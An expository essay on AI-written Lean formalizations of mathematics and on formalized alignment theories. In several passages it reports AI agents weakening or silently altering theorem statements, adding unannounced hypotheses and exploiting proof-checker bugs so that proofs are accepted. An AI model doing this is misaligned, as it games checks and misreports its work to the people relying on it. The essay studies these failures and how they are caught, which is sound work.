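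Buzzard collected several other figures for his April talk, though he listed Grinberg's book as 700 pages long when it has just over 500. A later Xena post, *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, reports that an OpenAI model formalized a counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős, together with the deep number theory behind it. UW PLSE's *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* describes a project at the cheap end, a University of Washington student's formalization of a paper on how computers round numbers.

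| Work | Lines of Lean | Time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grinberg's textbook | 130,000 | 1 week | $100,000 ($200 per page) |
| Two research-level lemmas | 12,000 | 4 days | $2,000 ($1,000 per lemma) |
| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions | 200,000 | 1 week | not disclosed |
| Counterexample to Erdős | 1.2 million | 3 weeks | not disclosed |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 11 days | $300,000 ($100–150 per page) |
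| Eight theorems on rounding | 5,000 | 2 workdays | a third of a week's allowance on a subscription |

The price per page for formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem is a rough figure, calculated from an estimated total price and Buzzard's figure of 2,000 to 3,000 pages for a full proof. Even so, formalizing research-level number theory in August seems to have cost no more per page than formalizing a graduate textbook did in March.

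Formalization will probably keep getting cheaper. About half the input in the textbook project went to agents that the team abandoned when it restarted the system, and Gloeckle and colleagues think that better organization alone could make such a project 3 to 10 times cheaper. They estimate that the background needed to state most modern research fills 1,000 to 10,000 textbooks. Formalizing them at $100,000 each would cost $100 million to $1 billion.

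These figures leave out most of the time people spend making sure that the agents proved the right theorem. Browning and colleagues took ten months to write their 50 *Annals* statements by hand. AI systems then proved 40 of them in under seven weeks.

### Definitions

Buzzard argued in April that definitions, not proofs, were holding AI back. Lean treats all definitions alike, but people find some much harder to write than others. Defining the natural numbers takes a couple of lines, while defining a Riemannian manifold, a curved space in which one can measure lengths and angles, took months of thought, experiment and review.

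He had tried an AI system on Hilbert modular forms, a family of highly symmetric functions that he needs for his own proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The system's first definition was wrong. After he complained, the second was less wrong and the third was nearly right, but by then he thought it would be easier to write the definition himself. He told the workshop that AI could not yet formalize complex definitions missing from Mathlib.

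The Fermat run in August made that claim out of date, since the agents had to build much of the missing theory themselves. But the run was an easier test of definitions than it looks, because the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem mentions only whole numbers. If an agent had defined modular forms slightly wrongly and the others had still completed the proof, the proof would still be valid, because the kernel checks every step from the definitions to the conclusion. A definition has to be right when it appears in the final statement or when other people want to use it. Anthropic says most of the code is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept.

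The classification of finite simple groups is a harder test, because its statement has to describe every group on the list. Axiom's version relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-written library. Buzzard wrote on Xena in November that he had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 that belong to no family. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that they are right. If one of these definitions described the wrong group, the real sporadic group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and Lean would not accept a proof. This check would not catch a definition so loose that it let in extra groups.

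A conjecture without a proof offers no such evidence. Buzzard mentions a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib before anyone can start on a proof.

Agents sometimes build on a faulty definition. The definition of the Bender–Knuth involution, a rule for changing certain entries in a table of numbers, takes up five pages of Grinberg's book. The agents formalizing the book wrote two definitions of it, both wrong. One ignored the conditions that protect some entries from being changed, and the other picked entries from the wrong end of the row. Agents still proved the lemmas that happened to hold for a faulty version. When a lemma failed, they left comments and counterexamples but did not trace the problem to the definition.

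*Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) gives a shorter example, from a logic textbook, in which an agent left two conditions out of the rule for "every". The rule allows us to go from "y has this property" to "everything has this property", provided that we have assumed nothing special about y. Without that condition, we could assume that y is even and conclude that every number is even. Lean accepted the faulty rule because it was still a valid definition.

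### Statements that prove too little

Even with correct definitions, an agent can prove less than the book does. Suppose a textbook shows that n(n+1)(n+2) is divisible by both 2 and 3 for every natural number n. Here are a faithful Lean statement and three unfaithful ones, without their proofs. The symbol `∣` means "divides" and `∧` means "and".

```lean
-- FAITHFUL. For every n, both 2 and 3 divide the product.
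theorem faithful (n : Nat) :
    2 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) ∧ 3 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)

-- DROPPED PART. Divisibility by 3 has disappeared.
theorem dropped_part (n : Nat) :
    2 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)

-- ADDED HYPOTHESIS. h assumes that n is already a multiple of 3.
theorem added_hypothesis (n : Nat) (h : 3 ∣ n) :
    2 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) ∧ 3 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)

-- NARROWED RANGE. h assumes that n is at most 7.
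theorem narrowed_range (n : Nat) (h : n ≤ 7) :
    2 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) ∧ 3 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)
```

All four statements are true, so Lean would accept a correct proof of any of them. The unfaithful ones are also easier to prove. If n is a multiple of 3, the product is too, and if n is at most 7, there are only eight cases to check.

In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) found all three faults in their own AI-written library, which covers part of a textbook on solving differential equations by computer. One definition in the book introduces three kinds of weight, but the Lean version defines only one. The Lean version of one theorem adds a condition limiting the size of a matrix. Another theorem, which the book states for n × n matrices for every n, became seven theorems, only for n from 1 to 7.

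An AI judge compared the Lean statements with the book. Two of the researchers regraded a sample of 20 of its verdicts and agreed with 18. In the other two cases, the judge had marked a faithful statement as unfaithful. Half the sample consisted of statements the judge had marked as unfaithful, so it can't be used to estimate how common unfaithful statements are.

*Beyond Compilation* (2026) reports that human reviewers judged 47 of 59 AI-written statements faithful. Six of the other 12 apparently didn't compile, which leaves six unfaithful statements among the 53 that Lean accepted. A later check found a seventh, which the reviewers had passed. That statement used Mathlib's standard definition of an infinite sum, which covers only series that converge whatever the order of their terms. It excludes series such as 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …, which converges in the usual calculus sense, so the Lean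 statement covered fewer series than the original. Counting this one, about one in eight accepted statements was unfaithful. The sample is small, and the rate surely depends on the model and the subject.

People working by hand don't obviously do better, since 11 of the 50 Lean statements from the *Annals* were faulty. Browning and colleagues also report that FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements, mostly of open problems, has needed 511 corrections of this kind.

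AI agents may also change a statement while trying to prove it. *Fyan* (2026) compares the first drafts of theorems in an AI-written library with the versions the agents finally proved. Some had changed in substance, including one on error bounds. Other proofs may then rely on an altered theorem.

#### How much people have to read

How much work it takes to check a statement depends on the definitions it uses and hardly at all on the length of the proof. In July 2026 an AI system found a counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck. In an ordinary group with four elements, combining four copies of any element gives the identity. Grothendieck had asked whether the corresponding fact holds for group schemes, which are geometric versions of groups. It fails for the AI system's counterexample, a group scheme of order 4. Buzzard's colleague Akhil sent him a 12-page AI-written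 argument. Buzzard refused to read it and asked for a Lean proof, which arrived four hours later. He needed less than five minutes to confirm that the statement was right and the proof compiled, because the statement used only concepts from Mathlib.

Learning to check whether a formalization is correct doesn't take years. The mathematician Mitchell Taylor says in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) that about ten hours of classes were enough to let him check later that AI systems had formalized his papers correctly. He had little programming experience and, by his own account, was probably the worst student in his Lean course. But he already knew what the theorems meant, because the papers were his own.

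A statement with many new definitions needs a more thorough audit. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) reports that AI agents wrote all the Lean code and the blueprint for a theorem behind a major result on quantum entanglement and computation. The team and one of the original paper's authors then reviewed the main statement and every definition it depends on, down to Lean's most basic notions. In *Lean-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) formalized 430 exercises from an algebra textbook and found that comparing the formal and informal versions was the most laborious step.

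### What "checked in Lean" means

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model, with Lean code for nearly half of them. Buzzard thinks the code is valuable evidence, but only once somebody has done a few tests. In a November post on Xena, he responds to two common reactions: the assumption that every paper with Lean code must be correct, and the argument that the code means very little because Lean had recently had bugs and AI systems cheat.

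First, someone has to compare the Lean statement with the theorem in the paper. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard considers the corollary impressive in itself and points out that OpenAI never claimed the code covered the main theorems. But a reader who sees a paper and a Lean file side by side could easily assume that it did.

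Someone also has to compile the code. When Anthropic sent Buzzard its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He would not vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Buzzard has no reason to think that OpenAI's papers will fail these tests. His complaint is that nobody had yet applied them systematically.

### Bugs in the checker

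Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture was one of several problems found in Lean in the summer of 2026. A week earlier, Lean's developers had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with help from an OpenAI model. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it. People who followed the recommended procedure for untrusted proofs, which uses a separate tool called comparator, were safe.

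The bug behind Kumar's proof was more serious. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the bug could also get past comparator. Lean's later release notes recommend an additional external checker, such as nanoda, to guard against such bugs.

An independent checker helps because programmers working separately rarely make the same mistake, so a false proof usually has to exploit a different bug in each program. Kumar's proof did so, but only with an outdated copy of nanoda, whose developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. This protection depends on the checker being truly independent. According to de Moura's postmortem, the Lean bug also affected a third checker, lean4lean, which reuses part of the official kernel's design.

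People writing honest proofs are unlikely to stumble on such bugs. The greater risk comes from an AI system trying hard to get a proof accepted. Kumar can't rule out that the model he used had seen the report of nanoda's bug, though he thinks the timing was a coincidence. Models that can find these faults also help remove them. Trail of Bits found the compiler fault while experimenting with an AI model for code review, and Lean's developers fully fixed it within five days.

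For a typical AI-written library, unfaithful statements are a far larger problem than bugs in the proof checker. Running a second checker to catch such bugs takes only computer time, but neither checker can detect that a theorem about n ≤ 7 should have covered every n.

### Can a formalization that nobody reads change a theory?

People formalizing by hand often learned something from getting stuck. Commelin found his simpler complex while trying to avoid formalizing a large piece of topology, and Kirchner's trouble with Isabelle led Zalta to revise his theory of abstract objects. If an agent works around a similar obstacle overnight, people may not learn that the obstacle existed.

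Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues argue in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it. Their main example is sphere packing. A group of mathematicians was already formalizing the 8-dimensional case when the company Math, Inc. produced its own AI-written proofs. The group tried to clean up the company's code, found it more trouble than it was worth, threw it away and continued with their own version, still with a lot of help from AI. Avigad and colleagues expect Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to have little lasting value for a similar reason. Nobody seriously doubted these theorems, so the formal proofs are useful only if the code helps people do more mathematics. Avigad and colleagues fear that spending millions of dollars on libraries nobody uses would also discourage better work, and they conclude that a lousy formalization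 is worse than none.

Their argument is weaker when people doubt the theorem, because a proof that nobody has read can still confirm or refute it. Avigad and colleagues accept that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations helped to convince mathematicians, who found the written proof mostly incomprehensible. The counterexample to Grothendieck's question is an even clearer case. The Lean code made the result believable within a day, although it did not supply the idea. Buzzard checked the statement without studying the proof, and algebraic geometers now have to give a different answer to a question that had been open for 60 years.

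It is less clear whether such a proof can lead people to change a definition. The best evidence that AI formalization can do this comes from the student at the University of Washington. The paper used a rule called rounding to odd. If a number falls between two that the computer can store, the rule chooses the one whose last binary digit is 1. The student noticed that Claude had added hypotheses to some theorems without saying so, and asked it to remove them. After several failed attempts, Claude found a counterexample. The paper had not fully specified the rule, so the student and a co-author completed the definition and excluded one number format.

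Claude then found a second counterexample, for formats that store only one binary digit. Such a format can store 2 and 4 but not 3. The only digit it keeps for 2 or 4 is 1, so both count as odd, and the basic rule can't choose between them when rounding 3. One theorem therefore needed a hypothesis that the paper had left out.

This was a real redefinition, and the student wrote none of the 5,000 lines. But UW PLSE's account shows that if the student had checked only whether Lean accepted the proofs, the extra hypotheses would have stayed and the definition would still be incomplete. The student could skip the proofs but had to read the statements, ask why they differed from the paper's, and know enough about rounding to recognize a real problem.

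A project can routinely check suspected errors with the source's author. In *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026), which formalizes parts of a probability textbook, agents pass suspected errors to the book's author, and the team records as corrections those the author confirms. The same practice would address the worry that agents silently fixed mistakes in the literature on Fermat's Last Theorem.

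Taylor lets AI systems formalize a proof on their own when he only wants to know whether it is correct, and guides the definitions and statements himself when he wants to explore the structure of a proof or a field. He still thinks that formalizing a theorem by hand, to Mathlib's standard, gives perhaps the deepest understanding of it. But the quick automated checks also help him develop proofs. His papers on differential equations can run to over 100 pages, in five or six largely separate parts that have to fit together at the end. Once Lean has accepted one part, he can take more risks with the next.

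#### Mathlib and Tau Ceti

Mathlib's contributors insist on careful human review, which limits how fast the library can grow. AI-written code usually lacks such review. According to Gloeckle and colleagues, Mathlib now grows at a roughly constant rate. It took nine years to reach 2.3 million lines, an average of about 250,000 a year. At that pace, reviewers would need almost five years to review the 1.2 million lines that OpenAI's model wrote in three weeks for the Erdős counterexample, even if they accepted no other code.

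Tau Ceti, the library behind Axiom's statement of the classification, avoids the queue by forgoing human code review. People decide what the library should cover, and AI systems write and review everything in it. The reviewing systems are told to look for definitions that don't capture the intended concept and theorems that are true only because nothing satisfies their conditions. Tau Ceti's developers want a large library that others can build on, and say they leave clarifying mathematics to people. Mathlib contributors may adopt and improve anything they find useful.

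The developers accept that nobody should trust an AI-written definition at first. They hope to earn trust by proving many further theorems that use it, since a wrong definition should eventually conflict with something mathematicians already know. The Bender–Knuth episode gives this some support, because the faulty definitions made certain lemmas false and agents found counterexamples, though they failed to act on them. But the method depends on having many known results to compare with. Someone developing a new theory may have only a few, and would have to judge the definitions mostly by whether they capture the original idea.

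## Which alignment theories have been formalized, and what came of it?

Alignment theorists have few established facts about artificial agents to test a definition against. Even so, researchers have formalized parts of at least three alignment theories in proof assistants. One is about a system that has to trust its successors, another is about where an agent ends and its environment begins, and the third is about checking an AI system's answers by having it debate another system.

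### Trusting a successor's proofs

Imagine an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can install new versions of itself. A simple rule is to accept an update only if somebody has proved that it is safe, and only if it leaves the installation procedure, including the proof checker, unchanged. People then have to verify that procedure just once. But suppose an update may replace the procedure too. The original system is now safe only if it can rely on the proofs that every later version accepts, and to show that it can, we need a principle of the form

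if P is provable, then P.

No consistent logic of ordinary strength can prove this principle about itself. When P is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, the principle amounts to the claim that 0 = 1 is not provable, which means that the logic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, such a logic cannot prove its own consistency.

Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of agent foundations began, worked on the problem with Ramana Kumar of the University of Cambridge. Their 2015 paper, *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, avoids the limit imposed by Gödel's theorem by making a stronger assumption for each act of trust.

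Fallenstein and Kumar used two copies of HOL (higher-order logic), the logic of the proof assistant HOL4. HOL4 runs on the outer copy, and the inner copy is a mathematical object defined within it. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, had already proved that whatever the inner copy proves is true in all its models. Fallenstein and Kumar added about 1,800 lines of code, supported by 1,000 lines of proof script, to build a model in which a statement means the same inside as outside. If the inner copy proves P, then P is true in that model, and therefore true. However, the model requires a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinity so large that HOL cannot prove it exists.

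Proofs in the inner copy cannot assume this cardinal, so the trick works only once. To repeat it, Fallenstein and Kumar assume several such cardinals, each larger than the last. With n + 1 of them, we can trust proofs that assume n. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. The system installs v only if it has a proof that, for every t,

if there are t nested cardinals, then Safe(t, v).

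Suppose we want the original system to be safe for three updates, and we assume three cardinals. We can then trust the proof about its replacement as far as two cardinals, which makes the replacement safe for two updates. The replacement's own successor is safe for one. Each update reduces both the number of cardinals and the number of updates left to cover by one. To cover any number of updates, we need arbitrarily long series of cardinals. A still larger infinity called a Mahlo cardinal provides them, and set theorists quite often assume that one exists.

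Fallenstein had already proposed this technique on paper with Nate Soares, so the project mostly confirmed that it works. The technique was harder to carry out than it had seemed in theory. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) says that the most important difficulty came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets a single definition serve many types. The definition of a list, for example, covers both lists of numbers and lists of truth values. Fallenstein and Kumar had to tag every object in the model with its type, because otherwise objects of different types could have become the same set. These problems seem to come from HOL rather than self-trust, and the theory did not change.

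Fallenstein and Kumar planned to build toy agents in HOL that reason in this way, and the Future of Life Institute gave them a grant for it, which the code repository *hol-reflection* acknowledges. The work's clearer influence has been on proof assistants, through the earlier soundness proof. Kumar and colleagues say that this proof removed an obstacle to HOL systems adopting a better rule for defining constants. In *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading*, Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach started from the same formalization to study a version of HOL in which one constant can have different definitions at different types. The work also led to Candle, a proof assistant whose machine code has itself been proved sound. Such a proof would rule out kernel bugs like those people found in Lean in 2026, provided that HOL4 checked the proof correctly.

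### Cartesian frames

In autumn 2020 Scott Garrabrant, also at MIRI, published a series of posts on Cartesian frames. Most theories of agency start with an agent that receives inputs and produces outputs. Garrabrant wanted to derive these notions from something simpler, so that one could treat either a football team or one of its players as the agent and compare the two descriptions.

A Cartesian frame is a table. Each row is a way the agent could choose to be, each column is a way the environment could be, and each cell is the world that results. Formally, it consists of a set A of rows, a set E of columns and a function from A × E to a set W of possible worlds. Here is a two-by-two example:

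| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Leave umbrella | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

An agent controls a fact if some row makes it true in every column and some row makes it false in every column. This agent controls whether it has an umbrella, but not whether it rains.

An agent observes a fact if it can make its behaviour depend on that fact in any way. For any two rows, the table must have a row that gives the same worlds as the first when the fact is true and the same worlds as the second when it is false. The agent in the table does not observe the rain, because it has no row for taking the umbrella only if it rains. If we add that row and another for taking the umbrella only if it is sunny, the agent observes the rain. Garrabrant proved that, apart from one degenerate case, no agent both controls and observes the same fact.

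Kumar set out to formalize the theory in HOL4. One of his early questions to Garrabrant, in the comments on the posts, was whether finite tables would be enough. In HOL4, the collection of all frames had to be a set, which is impossible if frames can be any size. Any set of frames could serve as the rows of a new frame, so there would be at least as many frames as sets of frames, contradicting Cantor's theorem. Some restriction was therefore necessary in any software. Garrabrant replied that little would be lost by using only finite tables, since he had mostly imagined those, though a later extension to agents that choose at random might need infinite ones.

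#### A false claim about control

The clearest error was in Garrabrant (2020), in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*. Suppose an agent can choose which of two games to play. The post claimed that it then controls exactly the facts it could control in at least one of the games. Kumar replied with a counterexample, given here as two games about whether a light is on:

| | Game A, column 1 | Game A, column 2 | Game B, column 1 | Game B, column 2 |
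|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | off | on | on | off |
| Row 2 | on | on | off | off |

In game A the agent can make sure the light is on, but can't make sure it is off. In game B it is the other way round, so the agent doesn't control the light in either game. If the agent can choose the game, it does control the light, because it can turn the light on with row 2 of game A and off with row 2 of game B.

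Garrabrant deleted the claim and commented, "This is the danger of “Trivial” proofs." He explained that early versions of the theory dealt only with what an agent can ensure, and that control came later. The corresponding claim about ensuring is true, apart from degenerate cases, which makes the mistake easy to understand. Five other claims in the same post still have "Trivial" as their whole proof.

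#### Eight definitions of observing

A later post gives eight definitions of what it means to observe something and argues that they are equivalent. Kumar's comments on it led to several corrections.

One step divided an agent into a part that decides what to do in some worlds and a part that decides in others, and treated the combined parts as isomorphic to the original. If we divide the four-row umbrella agent into a part for rain and a part for sun, each part has four rows, and the combined table has 16. Only four of those 16 rows lead to different results, so the combined table is equivalent to the original once we merge duplicates, but not isomorphic to it. Garrabrant corrected the symbol, but Kumar still had to prove the weaker claim. Kumar proved it with help from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, under the added conditions that the sets of worlds do not overlap and that the agent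 can observe each set. Another step was valid only if no two columns were the same, and Kumar and Shah repaired it by merging duplicate columns first.

The definitions also gave conflicting results for a table with no rows and no columns. One implies that the agent observes everything, and another implies that it does not. Kumar confirmed that an exception for agents with no options solves the problem. Garrabrant also ruled out the case where there are no possible worlds.

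These mistakes are much like those in refereed mathematics. Roby also confused objects that were not isomorphic, and several of the *Annals* theorems lacked a condition to exclude a trivial case. Formalizing Cartesian frames seems to have refuted one minor claim and led to a handful of repairs. The definitions changed only for empty tables, and none of the corrections affected the theorem that control and observation exclude each other.

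HOL4's role in finding the mistakes is less certain. Kumar does not say in the comments which ones were found using the proof assistant, and a careful reader could have found all of them on paper. But someone formalizing the series has to check what happens to an agent with no options, while few readers would get to the eleventh post and check this.

The theory also has an odder consequence, which Garrabrant pointed out. If we add a column to the umbrella table for a meteor that hits the Earth before the agent is born, no row guarantees that the agent has an umbrella, so by definition the agent no longer controls whether it has one. A later post recovers the everyday notion of control by letting us assume that there is no meteor. Checking the theory in HOL4 could not have revealed this problem, because the definition is consistent.

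### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. They modelled the judge as a computer with limited time and showed that, if both sides play perfectly, the judge can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But their model gave the debaters unlimited computing power, which no real system has, and it covered only arguments without randomness.

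In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a version called doubly-efficient debate, which also limits the debaters' computing power. It deals with long computations that repeatedly query an oracle, which stands for human judgment and gives yes-or-no answers that can be random. One debater, Alice, goes through the computation and states the probability of a yes at each query. The other, Bob, can accept or challenge each number. If he accepts, the answer is drawn at random using that probability, and the debate continues. At the first challenge, the judge queries the oracle enough times to tell whether Alice's number was about right, and the debate ends.

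The main theorem is that if the correct answer is yes, an honest Alice wins more than half the time whatever Bob does, and if it is no, the same is true of an honest Bob, whatever Alice does. The number of queries the judge needs depends on how sensitive the computation is to small errors, not on how long it is.

*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, a Google DeepMind project from 2023, proves this theorem in Lean. It counts the players' queries to the oracle, but not their memory use or other computing time. The proof therefore confirms that the right side wins and bounds the number of queries, but it does not establish the full limits on computation that "doubly-efficient" refers to.

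The formalization also changed a definition. The theorem applies to computations that are K-Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in the oracle's probabilities changes the probability of the final answer by at most K times as much. If K is 5, for example, and every probability shifts by up to one percentage point, the final probability shifts by up to five. The original paper required this for every pair of similar oracles, while the Lean version requires it only for pairs that include the actual oracle. A computation that relies on a particular group of people therefore has to tolerate small errors in their judgments, but its behavior with people who think very differently doesn't matter.

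The new condition is easier to meet, so the theorem covers slightly more computations. The project therefore confirmed the existing result and added a small new one, but the change of definition is too slight to affect conclusions about debate. The more contested questions are about the model, which represents people as an oracle with a fixed probability of answering yes to each query. A person's answers may change if they get tired or a debater manipulates them.

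### Would proof assistants help agent foundations?

Quinn Dougherty, who writes about formal verification and AI safety, doubts that proof assistants would help much. Dougherty thinks agent foundations researchers care less about Buzzard's project to put mathematics into Lean than about the understanding Tao has described, where a mathematician knows a proof well enough to tell a harmless typo from a fatal one. If the theorems become too intricate and the proofs too long for people to follow, a proof assistant will not restore that understanding.

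Dougherty illustrates this with an alien who sends us a gigabyte of Coq code that supposedly proves a famous conjecture. Running the code doesn't mean we have to believe the theorem, since the statement could be wrong or Coq could have a bug. A friend of Dougherty's suggested splitting a million lines of code into a thousand pieces and giving each piece to a different expert. Dougherty guesses that this would make us two or three times as sure as trusting Coq alone, but finds it unsatisfying because no single person would understand the whole proof.

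The example seems too pessimistic for a theorem like Fermat's, which takes one line to state. It is more convincing for alignment, where Dougherty suspects that even the statement of a useful theorem could be so messy that people would need software to write it. Dougherty also worries about AI systems that do alignment research and present their results as formal proofs. Even if every proof were correct, people who rely on results they do not understand could gradually lose control of their future.

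The field may also not be ready for formalization. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) argues that the subject is neither quite mathematics nor quite science. Mathematicians can study any axioms they like, but Altair is trying to understand powerful agents, a real phenomenon, using almost only mathematics. Experiments don't seem relevant to Altair, because such agents do not exist yet and current AI models do not show the relevant behaviour. Altair is defending the lack of experiments and does not discuss proof assistants. But if researchers are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones, as Altair says, formalizing the current definitions could be premature. Garrabrant, for instance, presented a different theory, finite factored sets, within a year of the first posts on Cartesian frames.

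One critic replied to Altair's post that most elegant mathematics never turns out to describe anything, and that mathematics gives an unjustified impression of certainty until somebody shows that the model fits. The critic also argued that a theory of agents should at least explain something about humans and existing AI systems. Another commenter answered that Turing machines and information theory also came from thinking about first principles. If the critic is right, formalization could do some harm by making a theory look better supported than it is.

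The best argument for formalizing alignment theories starts from MIRI's reason for the reflection project, which was Fallenstein's warning that people who work only on the theory may misjudge where the practical difficulties lie. The trouble with polymorphism confirmed this. The warning is a good reason to formalize a theory that somebody intends to build into software, but a weaker reason to formalize one like Cartesian frames, which is meant to help people think about agents.

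A better argument for formalizing theories of that kind is that it can help find the right objects. Altair compares agent foundations to the study of computation, where Turing's machines and Alonzo Church's very different calculus define the same computable functions. Mathematicians took this as a sign that they had found a natural concept. Garrabrant's eight definitions of observing are a modest attempt at the same thing, and their agreement is evidence only if the proofs of equivalence are right. Kumar found and repaired gaps in some of those proofs, so the case for the concept is stronger than when Garrabrant posted it.

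## Can decision theories for agents that reason about their own code be formalized?

Cartesian frames describe what an agent could do but not what it should choose. A decision theory has to specify that choice, which is harder when an agent can read its own code and the code of the programs it deals with. Part of the theory of such agents already consists of theorems, and several groups have formalized it. The rest depends on what *would* happen if a program chose differently, which nobody has defined in general.

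### Cooperation by proof

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 0.

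Now suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would defect against a copy with one extra space in its code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove from the standard axioms of arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as those axioms prove only true statements about the programs, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

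When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. Vladimir Slepnev showed that they cooperate, using Löb's theorem. Write □P for "P has a proof". The theorem is:

if a system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

A formal system can prove "if P has a proof in this system, then P" only when it can prove P itself, which is why Fallenstein and Kumar needed stronger assumptions for self-trust. The proof of this result uses a sentence H that refers to itself and means "if H has a proof, then P".

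1. Suppose H has a proof. The system can then also prove that H has a proof. Putting the two together gives a proof of P, so □H → □P.
2. We assumed □P → P, so □H → P.
3. Line 2 is what H states, so the system has proved H.
4. The system can therefore prove □H, and line 2 gives P.

For the two FairBots, let A mean that the first cooperates with the second, and B that the second cooperates with the first.

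1. By the definition of FairBot, □B → A and □A → B.
2. So if A and B both have proofs, both are true.
3. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each, so □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Together, these lines give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves "A and B", so both programs find their proofs and cooperate.

The story about waiting is just as consistent with mutual defection. Two FairBots cooperate because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. CupodBot instead cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though their rule sounds friendlier, and the proof is the same five lines with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

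### What the formal versions had to add

The pen-and-paper argument is short because it leaves out how a program can contain its own code and how long that program may search for a proof.

#### Quoting a program

In *Löb's Theorem*, Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein (2016) worked on the first problem in Agda. Gross writes in *lob* that the project grew partly out of a MIRI workshop on decision theory in June 2015. A program can refer to its own code by storing a template of itself with a hole in it, then filling the hole with a quoted copy of the template. In Agda, every expression needs a type. The template's type has to include the type of whatever fills the hole, which is the template again, so the type would be infinitely long. Gross et al. avoided this by putting the template in a container that hides the type of the hole.

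They also had to word the rule for concluding □P so that it applies only when P has been proved, not merely assumed. Otherwise the system could prove P → □P for every P, which would make every truth provable.

They define a general type of programs that can play the game, but leave proving FairBot's cooperation in that setting as an exercise. Their formal proof that two FairBots cooperate uses a simpler language, which lacks this type and has Löb's theorem as an axiom. They prove Löb's theorem separately, for other small languages.

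In *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, Bailitis, Kirst and Forster (2025) tried to avoid the tedious work of describing proofs within arithmetic by assuming an axiom that lets arithmetic represent any function, one input at a time. This gave them a formula □P for "P has a proof" that is correct for each statement P, which is enough for Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. It was too weak for Löb's theorem, because arithmetic also has to prove rules about the formula, such as □P → □□P, whether or not P has a proof. They had to assume these rules in Rocq, but in Isabelle they proved Löb's theorem without extra axioms by adding about 100 lines to Paulson's formalization of Gödel's theorems.

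#### Limiting the search

Because a real program can't search forever, Duclaux and colleagues let each program search only for proofs of up to k symbols, and formalized the resulting theory in Lean. AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines in about two months. An earlier formalization, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026), covers nine programs, and its AI pipeline independently reproved 40 of the 45 results about how pairs of these programs play.

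Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell studied bounded programs of this kind in 2022, but only listed requirements for the proof system. Duclaux and colleagues had to choose a particular system in order to count symbols. Their system treats "cooperate" and "defect" alike, so swapping the two words throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length.

This symmetry settles a question that Critch and colleagues had left open: what happens when a bounded FairBot meets CupodBot? Each program is the other with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped, so either both find their proofs or neither does. If both did, FairBot would cooperate even though CupodBot had proved that FairBot would defect, which is impossible in a system that proves only true statements. So both searches fail, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

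A person can check this argument in a few minutes, so checking it in Lean adds little confidence. Choosing an exact proof system mattered more, because the argument might fail in a system without the symmetry. Duclaux and colleagues also used Löb's theorem to answer other questions from the 2022 paper and to refute one of its examples.

When proofs are limited in length, proving that a search fails can take more symbols than the search allowed, a difficulty that the unlimited theory avoids. For example, a program might search for a proof of up to k symbols that it will defect against a copy of itself, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proved statement would be false. So it defects, but there is no proof of up to k symbols that it does.

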